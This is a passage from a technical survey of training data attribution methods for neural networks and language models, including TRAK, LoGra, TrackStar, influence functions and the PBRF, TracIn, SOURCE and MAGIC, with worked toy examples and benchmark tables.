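TRAK then treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are these short vectors. For a linear classifier, statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of removing an example. It even divides by the share of the curvature that remains, the correction that fixed the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Park and colleagues found that they could drop this division without making the predictions worse, as *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) recounts. The simplified score is

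score of example i = φ_query · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_i × (1 − p_i)

Here φ is the projected gradient of the model's output, Φ is the table of these vectors for all training examples, and p_i is the probability of the correct answer on example i. The last factor is the error coefficient for the correct answer. The method also averages over several separately trained models, so it depends less on the randomness of one training run.

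TRAK stores one short vector per training example and model, plus a small square matrix. Park and colleagues compare it with datamodels, which are scores fitted to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. They report that TRAK can match datamodels on an image dataset and a language-understanding task while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

The random matrix is the bottleneck for large models. Choe and colleagues calculate that it would take 128 terabytes for 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected values. TRAK's software generates the matrix in pieces instead of storing it, but *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) shows that running time then grows with the number of projected values.

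Projecting to too few numbers can also destroy the ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves in a theoretical setting that reducing d parameters to k numbers multiplies an example's influence on itself by about k/d, while the bound on scores between unrelated examples shrinks only with the square root of k/d. If k/d is one in 10,000, the influence becomes 10,000 times smaller but the bound only 100 times smaller. A strong influence can survive this, but a weak one may become indistinguishable from the scores of unrelated examples.

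### LoGra: projecting the two halves of a gradient

LoGra, a method by Choe and colleagues, avoids the huge random matrix. Like EK-FAC, it handles a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, projecting each vector and then multiplying the results. For the layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, projecting each side to 64 numbers gives a product of 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices together have about 246,000 entries, compared with 9.7 billion for a single matrix that projects the whole gradient. For the model with 8 billion parameters, LoGra reduces the 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte.

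The curvature matrix is now small enough to compute directly from the projected gradients and invert, so LoGra does not need EK-FAC's assumption of independence. However, LoGra loses any part of a gradient that lies outside the projected directions. Choe and colleagues justify this loss by comparing projection to damping, which multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature h by h/(h + λ). When λ = 1, this factor is 0.91 for h = 10 and 0.09 for h = 0.1. If gradients are also typically larger in steep directions, flat directions contribute little after damping, and a projection can discard them completely. This argument supports keeping the steepest directions, but random directions did better on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect that their way of finding the steep directions did not suit transformers.

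They measured the cost on one GPU, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text:

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |
| Training–query pairs scored per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |

For 256 queries, EK-FAC would have taken 11,300 GPU hours, or about $45,000 at the $4 per hour that Choe and colleagues quote. LoGra needs about 59 hours to compute and store the training gradients, judging by its measured speed, and less than two hours to score all 256 queries.

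Most of this gain comes from reading stored gradients instead of recomputing them, and part comes from handling 256 queries at once. With four queries at a time, as in the EK-FAC test, LoGra scored 1,600 pairs per second, about 130 times as many as EK-FAC. EK-FAC could also have handled more queries per pass by using the compressed query gradients of Grosse and colleagues. In tests with retrained models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

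### TrackStar: comparing directions only

Uncorrected influence scores often put the same unusual texts at the top because their gradients are very large. Choe and colleagues countered this by adjusting each score for the training example's influence on itself. TrackStar, the method of *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), goes further and removes the length of every gradient. It applies these steps to both the training example and the query:

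1. Divide each entry of the gradient by the typical size of that entry, which the Adam optimiser records during training.
2. Project the result to a much shorter vector.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a curvature matrix estimated from projected gradients of both the training data and the queries.
4. Divide by the vector's length.

The score is the inner product of the two vectors. Each vector contains a factor of R^(−1/2), so their product contains R^(−1), the inverse curvature matrix of an influence function. The final step turns the score into a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1.

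TrackStar stores one short vector per training example. It scored all 365 million examples (160 billion tokens) in the training set of an 8-billion-parameter model, without first filtering them by shared words. If each vector had 65,536 entries of two bytes, the vectors would take up about 48 terabytes.

TrackStar discards the part of the gradient that the projection removes and, because its scores are cosine similarities, the size of the effect. The scores therefore don't estimate how much the query's loss would change.

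### A different quantity from the leave-one-out effect

Even a perfect inverse would not make these scores match retraining. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the mismatch in neural networks to five causes. The three larger ones are that influence functions describe a change that starts from the finished model while retraining starts from scratch, that damping keeps the parameters close to their old values, and that the finished model has usually not converged. The other two, the straight-line approximation and errors in computing the inverse, were small in comparison.

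The first three causes are differences in the question, so Bae and colleagues defined the quantity that damped influence functions do approximate. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a finished model with parameters θ_s, it consists of the parameters θ that minimise

average change in predictions − ε × loss on z + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²

In plain terms, take the finished model and make it worse on example z, while changing its predictions on the training data and its parameters as little as possible. The first term uses a Bregman divergence to measure the change in predictions. For next-token prediction, this works out to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities:

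Σ_v p_old(v) × log(p_old(v) / p_new(v))

For a small parameter change Δ, the first term is approximately ½ΔᵀGΔ. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

Δ ≈ ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ_s)

This is the damped influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix. It does not require a converged model, because the finished model's predictions replace the original training targets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents the PBRF as a way to define influence without unrealistic assumptions.

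The mean example illustrates how the questions differ. Suppose that training starts at θ = 0 and stops at 2, before reaching the mean of 3. Then remove the number 6:

| Procedure | Resulting θ |
|---|---|
| Continue training from 2 until convergence | 2 |
| Train again from 0 for the same number of steps | 1.33 |
| PBRF without damping | 0.67 |
| Influence estimate | 1 |

Continuing training without the number 6 leaves θ unchanged, because the extra training alone would raise θ by 1 and removing 6 lowers it by 1. This makes 6 appear to have no effect. The PBRF leaves out the effect of training for longer, but its result still differs from that of an equally long run without 6. The influence estimate is a straight-line approximation to the PBRF.

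For networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared the changes in test loss predicted by influence functions with three kinds of measured change. The table shows the correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
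| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The agreement with the PBRF is convincing. The low correlations with retraining are harder to interpret, because the researchers removed only 20 examples, one at a time, and the randomness of training can easily hide the effect of a single example. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 for a small unconverged network, but they looked at the 100 most influential examples and retrained from the finished model. For a two-layer transformer language model, Bae and colleagues found that incomplete convergence contributed most to the mismatch.

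An interpreter can still use influence scores to find training texts tied to a prediction in the finished model, meaning that if the model became slightly worse on the text, the prediction would also become less likely. This can reveal wrong labels, or texts that rely on the same parameters as the query. The scores do not show that a model trained without the text would behave differently. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. When they tested EK-FAC against the PBRF, it did about as well as LiSSA and better than gradient products. This result supports the approximation of G, but does not test how closely the PBRF resembles actual training.

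### Does better curvature give better scores?

If influence functions approximate a different quantity, a more accurate Hessian might not bring the scores any closer to the results of retraining. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to compute the full Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of digits. It measured the scores' accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data and the outputs predicted by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset. Each setting required retraining about 5,000 models.

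Better curvature did give better scores. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix came first, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The differences narrowed as the networks approached convergence. The table divides the total decline from the full Hessian to K-FAC among the individual simplifications, for a network with eight layers:

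| Simplification | Share of matrix error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of matrix error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Factoring each layer (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

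Hong and colleagues conclude that factoring the layers does the most damage, which is true of the error in the matrix but not always of the scores. After 10 epochs (passes through the data), the Gauss-Newton step accounted for most of the lost accuracy, even though the matrix error it added was barely measurable. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the interactions between layers reduced accuracy the most. Language models rarely converge and have many layers, so both steps could matter for them. However, the experiment used no transformers and no damping, and the researchers warn that the methods may rank differently on larger models.

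### Current software

*dattri* (2024) collected many attribution methods and benchmarks in one library, mostly for smaller models. Newer libraries focus on language models. Kronfluence implements EK-FAC, and LogIX implements LoGra. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first open-source version of TrackStar, along with EK-FAC and other methods. Its users can store compressed gradients on disk and search them for each new query, or stream the training data without storing gradients. Streaming avoids compression but requires another pass over the data for new queries.

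*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) saves work without changing the scores. The library can store a layer's gradient either as a full matrix or as separate input and output-gradient vectors for each token, and it picks whichever makes the next calculation more efficient. For the layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the separate vectors take less space for texts of up to 614 tokens. On average, the library processed 3.2 times as many examples per second as the fastest competitor, and it ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. Some of the speed advantage comes from projecting the gradients, which Kronfluence does not support. Each speed test covered only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, so searching the full training data of such a model would still be a huge task.

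Even with faster software, the scores still differ from the results of retraining. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared the scores for 50 queries with the results of 400 retrained models. EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. Two methods that take the training run into account did better on the same test. SOURCE, which uses several checkpoints, reached 0.387, and MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step, reached 0.983.

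## Training order: scores that follow the training run

Influence functions use gradients and curvature at the final parameters, so if a model trains on the same document in its first hour and again in its last, both copies get the same score. This is true although later training had far more time to undo the effect of the early copy.

The one-parameter model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows the problem. Suppose θ starts at 0 and training takes one gradient step per number, with a learning rate of 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway to the number. In the order 6, 1, 2, 3, θ becomes 3, 2, 2 and finally 2.5. In the order 1, 2, 3, 6, it becomes 0.5, 1.25, 2.125 and finally 4.06.

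| | 6 comes first | 6 comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Final θ | 2.5 | 4.06 |
| Final θ without the step on 6 | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| True change from skipping 6 | −0.375 | −1.94 |
| Influence estimate | −0.875 | −0.48 |

When 6 comes first, its update is larger (3 instead of 1.94), but each of the three later steps halves what is left of it, leaving only an eighth. The influence function still gives the larger estimate when 6 comes first, because its estimate grows with the error that remains on 6, and that error is smaller just after a step on 6.

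The problem is worse for models trained in stages, as most language models are. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, point out that an influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for every stage. But the model may have forgotten some of what it learned in the first stage by the end of the second.

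### TracIn: adding up the steps

TracIn, the method introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, starts from the idea of measuring the loss on the query before and after every training step and crediting the change to the training example used in that step. These credits add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

Doing this literally would require choosing the query before training begins. TracIn therefore estimates each change from gradients. If a step moves the parameters from θ_t to θ_{t+1}, the loss on the query q changes by approximately

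L(q, θ_{t+1}) − L(q, θ_t) ≈ ∇L(q, θ_t) · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)

A step of plain gradient descent on the example z, with learning rate η_t, is

θ_{t+1} − θ_t = −η_t ∇L(z, θ_t)

Substituting this gives a credit of η_t ∇L(q, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t), where a positive value means a fall in the loss. If a step uses a batch of b examples, each example's credit is calculated from its own gradient and divided by b. In a test on handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978.

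Developers rarely keep the parameters from every step, but they often save checkpoints. The practical version of TracIn adds up the gradient products at those:

score of z for q = Σ_c η_c ∇L(z, θ_c) · ∇L(q, θ_c)

Sample B from the Paris example, "After moving to France, she settled in" followed by "Lyon", shows how a score can change sign during training. The query is again "Paris" after "The capital city of France is". Suppose that at an early checkpoint the model has learned only that "the" is a common word, so after both prefixes it gives "the" a probability of 0.8 and each city 0.1. At the late checkpoint, it gives the same probabilities as the finished model. The similarity of the hidden states is 0.8 at both checkpoints, and the gradients are taken with respect to the output weights.

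| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on B ("Paris", "Lyon", "the") | 0.1, −0.9, 0.8 | 0.92, −0.92, 0 |
| Errors on the query | −0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | −0.02, 0.02, 0 |
| Gradient product | +0.368 | −0.029 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Contribution to the score | +0.0368 | −0.0015 |

Early in training, a step on B helps the query because it makes "the" less likely, and this outweighs the harm from making the wrong city more likely. Later, only the choice of city is left to learn, and a step on B makes "Paris" less likely. TracIn's total for B is +0.035, so B counts as a supporter, but a score from the late checkpoint alone would make it an opponent.

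Real checkpoints also rank examples differently. With an image classifier trained on partly mislabelled data, an early checkpoint ranked many mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more trucks there. In the digits experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did. The loss is nearly flat at the end of training, so the gradients there are small. Choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling quickly works better than spacing them evenly.

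TracIn is a decomposition, so it handles duplicates differently from a leave-one-out effect. If the two Warsaw documents are always in the same batch, they have the same gradient at every step, and each gets about 0.34, half of the total fall in the loss. Each document's Data Shapley value is also about 0.34, but its leave-one-out effect is only 0.014.

The checkpoint version, though, loses much of the information about order. It evaluates every training example at every checkpoint, whether the model saw the example before or after that checkpoint, and can also score a text that was never in the training data. The TracIn paper suggests that ignoring the order may be an improvement, because another run would use a different order. This argument is reasonable for a model that passes over its data many times, but much less so for a model that sees each document once.

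Even the step-by-step version leaves out what happens to an update later in training. In the run that starts with 6, it uses the full update of 3 rather than the 0.375 that remains. It also leaves out that other samples would probably have taught the model that "the" is wrong after both French prefixes, even without B.

### SOURCE: how much of an update survives

Following an update through the rest of training is called unrolling. Suppose the model sees z once, at step k, in a batch of b examples. To first order, training without it would change the final parameters by

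(η_k/b) × (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) × … × (I − η_{k+1}H_{k+1}) × ∇L(z, θ_k)

where T is the number of steps and H_t is the Hessian of the batch at step t. Each factor describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the difference that z made. For the number 6 at the start of the run, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0 − 6) = −0.375, exactly the true change. The inner product with the query's gradient at the end of training then gives the estimated change in the query's loss.

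Computing this in full requires the parameters from every step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly before their work had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each one. For a direction with curvature h and a segment of K steps with learning rate η, this gives two simple expressions:

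effect built up within the segment = gradient × (1 − exp(−ηKh)) / h

share that survives a later segment = exp(−ηKh)

Suppose that the learning rate η is 0.1 and a later segment has K = 100 steps. That segment erases all but 0.005 percent of the earlier effect in a direction with curvature 1, but leaves 90 percent of it in a direction with curvature 0.01. An early document's lasting effect is therefore mostly in flat directions, where later training changes it little.

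The expression for the effect within a segment also explains damping. In the flat direction, an undamped influence function would multiply the gradient by 1/h, or 100. SOURCE multiplies it by 9.5, because 100 steps are too few for the parameters to move that far. Adding damping of 1/(ηK), or 0.1 here, to h gives almost the same result, 9.1. A damped influence function is thus roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the damping accounts for the limited length of training.

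In their main tests, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. SOURCE distinguishes early segments from late ones, but it averages over an example's possible positions within a segment.

SOURCE had the biggest advantage where the assumptions behind influence functions are false. On networks trained for only three passes through noisy data, influence functions predicted the results of retraining less well than TracIn, although they had beaten it on networks closer to convergence. SOURCE did better than both. It also did well at predicting the effect of removing first-stage data from classifiers trained first on images from several domains, such as digits rotated by different angles, and then on one new domain. However, its LDS on GPT-2 was 0.387, so its predictions of retraining there are still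 far from reliable.

### MAGIC: differentiating the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by treating the entire training run as one long calculation. Each training example gets a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its loss, and a weight of 0 removes the example. The query's loss after training is a function of all these weights, and an example's score is the derivative of that loss with respect to the example's weight.

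The program computes these derivatives backwards, starting from the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters and reversing through the training steps one at a time. At each step, it calculates how the weight of every example in the batch affected the query's loss through that update, then carries the gradient back to the state before the step. This state includes Adam's running averages, so the calculation follows the optimiser that trained the model. To save storage, the program keeps only some states and recomputes the rest.

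MAGIC's predictions are accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of the training data and measured an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true ones in absolute terms, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

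This accuracy comes partly from an easier target. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting parameters and the data order fixed when they retrain, so only the removed data differs. They call this single-model attribution. It estimates what this particular run would have produced without the data, but removing the same data could have a different effect in a run with another seed. Averaging MAGIC scores over several seeds would estimate the typical effect, but would take correspondingly more compute.

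Quirke and colleagues estimate that MAGIC takes as much computation as three to five training runs for each query. Every query needs its own backward pass, so 50 queries would take the computation of 150 to 250 runs. For a single query, MAGIC can still be the fastest option. On the image classifier it took 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long because they first process all the training data.

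*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to score training examples for many queries. One backward pass can start from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients and return the same weighted sum of their scores. The paper's two methods, MAGE and SPELL, run a limited number of these passes, each paired with a forward pass, and approximate every query's scores as a combination of the measured sums. MAGE uses sums chosen to reproduce the scores themselves, while SPELL uses sums chosen to predict the results of retraining. For a language model with 92 million parameters, each beat the available alternatives at its own task. The approach should work best when the queries depend on overlapping training data, since a few sums can then capture most of the scores.

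### What "well-behaved" requires

Quirke and colleagues report that MAGIC's scores have a correlation above 0.9 with the effects of retraining without groups of examples "in well-behaved settings". The main requirement, according to the *Limitations* page of EleutherAI's Bergson software documentation, is that the query's loss must change smoothly as the data weights change. Lowering an example's weight by 2 percent should change the loss about twice as much as lowering it by 1 percent. If the loss changes erratically instead, a derivative is useless for predicting the effect of lowering the weight to zero.

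Many standard training set-ups are not smooth in this sense. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by running a few hundred steps of ordinary training and having MAGIC treat the resulting parameters as the starting point. However, the data from those first steps gets no score. MAGIC's predictions also become less accurate as more data is removed, and the drop was noticeable when 20 percent was missing.

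MAGIC also needs control over the training run. Quirke and colleagues note that for models such as Llama and Qwen, where only the final checkpoint is public, outsiders can apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to their own fine-tuning.

Long runs from random starting parameters are much harder than fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with every step back through training. At 0.45 percent, it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵⁹ over the run's 30,518 steps, but a 32-bit floating-point number can hold at most about 3.4 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7 percent of the scores were not finite. Clipping the gradient on the way back made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 with two seeds, which was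 statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Short stretches of training worked far better. On a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues computed scores over four separate 100-step stretches, and the median LDS was at least 0.86 in each. A gradient product at a single checkpoint had an LDS close to zero on the same test. But when they extended a stretch to 400 steps with the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08. That setting also used smaller batches, so the longer stretch may not be the only cause of the drop.

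The rankings did not carry over between runs, which is the most worrying result for interpretability. Lee and colleagues scored the same 512-token blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers, and the rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. So a block could rank near the top in one run for reasons that have little to do with its content. Broader patterns were stable, with worked arithmetic solutions and simple arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every comparison. The helpful and harmful effects almost cancelled in the average score, yet deleting all the worked solutions during a longer stretch of training left the model unable to solve any of 200 test problems, whereas it solved 148 after random deletions of the same size.

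### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution*, examined why scores that follow the training run go wrong. To measure an example's true effect, they skipped it in one training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the query's loss with that of the original run. They divided the errors into three sources: a formula that does not match the training set-up, the approximations in the method, and computational differences such as rounding. Errors from the last source were relatively small.

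The largest mismatch was the optimiser. Most unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent. With AdamW, an example also affects later steps through the running averages of past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that follows these averages too. The table gives the rank correlation of each version with the true effects, for models trained with AdamW:

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
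|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
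| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser raises the correlation in every row and roughly doubles it for the language models. The correlation can still be low, as it is for the convolutional network at the higher learning rate, where it rises by 500 percent but only to 0.09.

Most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation. Each step adds some error, more at a high learning rate, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. On both digit classifiers, scores for examples from the last few steps were therefore nearly perfect at every learning rate tested, while scores for examples from early steps were much worse. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. On digits, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors.

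The study's practical advice for choosing training data is to predict an example's effect only a limited number of steps ahead. The best distance in the digits experiment was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. This makes sense for selecting data during training, but someone who wants to explain a finished model can't ignore everything before the last 25 steps. The study did not test MAGIC, which follows the real optimiser but still relies on a straight-line approximation. MAGIC failed over long stretches in the arithmetic experiment, which is consistent with the study's results.

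### Distance to the final parameters

All the scores so far in this section require a query. Nishida and colleagues instead ask how much closer an example brought the model to its own final parameters. If θ* stands for those parameters, and Δ_t for the update at step t, the contribution of a batch is the fall in the squared distance:

contribution = ‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_{t+1}‖² = 2Δ_t · (θ* − θ_t) − ‖Δ_t‖²

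The first term on the right is large when the update points towards the final parameters, and the second is a penalty for the update's size. Over a whole run, the contributions add up to the squared distance between the starting and final parameters. The researchers divide a batch's contribution among its examples by treating each example's share of the update as its gradient times the learning rate.

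The score was applied to 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints per run. The score takes the order of the data into account, unlike the checkpoint version of TracIn, because it evaluates each example at the checkpoint just before the model saw it. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution peaked about 40,000 steps into the 143,000-step run. Until about step 70,000, at most around 1 percent of the examples moved the model away from its final parameters, but near the end 8 to 10 percent did.

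The kind of text that contributed most also changed during training, with literature relatively prominent early and science and computing more prominent later. This shift appeared in most runs, across model sizes and random seeds. TracIn-style scores did not show it consistently, because they depended on the subject of the query texts.

The score depends heavily on the endpoint. Endpoints much earlier than step 143,000 gave very different rankings, although step 140,000 gave nearly the same one (the rank correlation was 0.997). Distance between parameters is also an indirect measure of behaviour, since a large move in a flat direction may barely change any prediction.

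Nishida and colleagues checked their use of checkpoints by repeating parts of the smallest model's training and saving every step. The correlation between scores from the checkpoints and scores from every step was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. Both sets of scores assume plain gradient descent, while Pythia's developers used an adaptive optimiser, so the check does not cover the mismatch that caused so much error in the tests by Deng and colleagues.

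Like the error coefficient, the distance score is global, but it depends on how far a training step moved the model, not on the error left at the end of training. In the run on 6, 1, 2, 3, the numbers 2 and 3 are both 0.5 away from the final θ of 2.5, so their remaining errors are the same size. But θ was already at 2 when training reached the number 2, so that step didn't move it and contributed 0. The step on 3 moved θ from 2 to 2.5 and contributed 0.25.

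The two scores also treat faulty text differently. A wrong label or a garbled passage tends to have a large coefficient, but its large gradient also increases the size penalty in the distance score. A sentence that the model learned early and never forgot could have a coefficient near zero but a large contribution.

A large contribution still does not mean that the final model depends on the example. The step on 6 at the start of the run reduces the squared distance from 6.25 to 0.25, which is 96 percent of the total reduction. Without that step, the final θ would have been 2.125 instead of 2.5.

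## From token scores to document scores

A document's gradient is a sum with one term per token, so its influence score can be split into token scores. These can show which parts of the document the influence comes from. The method used to combine them strongly affects which documents rank highest.

### One term per position

Most of a transformer's parameters belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. At position t, a layer with weights W turns the input a_t into the output h_t = W a_t. If δ_t is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to h_t, the chain rule gives

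gradient for W = Σ_t δ_t a_tᵀ

Here δ_t a_tᵀ is the matrix of all products between an entry of δ_t and an entry of a_t. Yu and colleagues take the inner product of each term with the query's gradient, after a separate curvature correction H_ℓ for each layer ℓ:

score of position t = Σ_ℓ g_query,ℓ · H_ℓ⁻¹ (δ_t a_tᵀ)_ℓ

A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and we ignore the curvature. A document has two tokens, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 2) and output gradients 0.2 and −0.5. The tokens contribute (0.2, 0) and (−0.5, −1) to the document's gradient. If the query's gradient is (1, −1), the tokens' scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so the document's score is 0.7.

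A position's score depends on other tokens in the document, so it doesn't measure the effect of deleting the token at that position. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the hidden state at "in" carries information about Curie, and deleting "Curie" would change the hidden states, and therefore the scores, at every later position. The gradient also carries information backwards, because δ_t at "Curie" includes the loss on any later token that the model predicts using that position.

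Grosse and colleagues define a token's influence separately for its roles as a prediction target and as an input. For a target, they ask how the final parameters would change if one training update had left out the loss on that token. For an input, they imagine making the token's embedding slightly larger or smaller, and acknowledge that this definition is somewhat ambiguous. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares its token scores with those from EK-FAC and attributes the differences mainly to the two methods' definitions of a token's influence. A map of highlighted words is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition produced it.

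### Why well-learned tokens count for so little

The usual loss on a token with probability p, −log p, is also called the cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The derivatives of the two losses with respect to p are −1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)), so for every parameter in the model

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

The cross-entropy gradient is the negative log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p, so the two point in the same direction and differ only in length. The factor 1 − p is the sample's error coefficient for its own next token. With respect to the logits, the negative log-odds gradient always has a length between 1 and about 1.41, so nearly all the variation in the length of the cross-entropy gradient comes from 1 − p.

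Suppose the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 in a document about Curie, and gives 0.10 to an unrelated surname later in the text. The factor is then 0.01 for "Warsaw" and 0.90 for the surname. For a query about Curie's birthplace, the negative log-odds scores might be 1 for "Warsaw" and 0.1 for the surname, which overlaps slightly with the query by chance. Cross-entropy multiplies these scores by the factor, giving 0.01 and 0.09, so the surname counts nine times as much as the word that states the fact. Averaging over a document of 240 tokens then reduces the contribution of "Warsaw" to about 0.00004.

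Yu and colleagues call this loss of evidence "dilution" and propose two remedies. One is to compute the documents' gradients with the negative log-odds, and the other is to average only a document's highest token scores, usually the top ten.

The first remedy uses the negative log-odds, which gives a learned token roughly the weight it had before the model learned it. Because the model did not train on the negative log-odds, the score no longer estimates the effect of giving the document slightly more weight in training.

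### A benchmark of invented facts

To test the remedies, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model learned each one from.

In one task, each fact is a new function that returns the same new token for every input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, which average about 240 tokens and include tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The queries have the form "The output of f(67) is", a phrasing that appears in none of these documents. In the other task, each fact is a sorting rule, such as sending luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue. The queries describe objects using nouns and combinations of properties that don't appear in the training documents.

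If N documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them among the N highest-ranked documents. The table gives the recall, for 50 functions, of standard document scores, including BM25, a text-search formula that counts shared words and does not use the model.

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
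| Gradient product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, with distractors | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| BM25, with distractors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Recall falls for TRAK and EK-FAC as more documents restate each fact, but the model also trains on each document fewer times, which could contribute to the drop. Every run without distractors lasts about 1,000 steps, so the model trains on each document 200 times when there is one per fact and four times when there are 50. The size of TRAK's drop also depends on how much it compresses the gradients. Its recall falls from 0.88 to 0.07 with 4,000 numbers per document, and from 0.97 to 0.51 with 126,976.

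For every document about a fact, there is one distractor, a one-line document that copies the query's phrasing and ends in the same answer token but names a different function. The distractors reduce TRAK's recall to almost zero, partly because of its 1 − p factor, where p is averaged over the document's tokens. This factor is about 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors and below 0.01 for the real sources, which the model has memorised.

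Yu and colleagues treat a high score for a distractor as a mistake. But each distractor trains the model to produce the right answer token after almost the same words as in the query, so the high score may partly reflect real influence.

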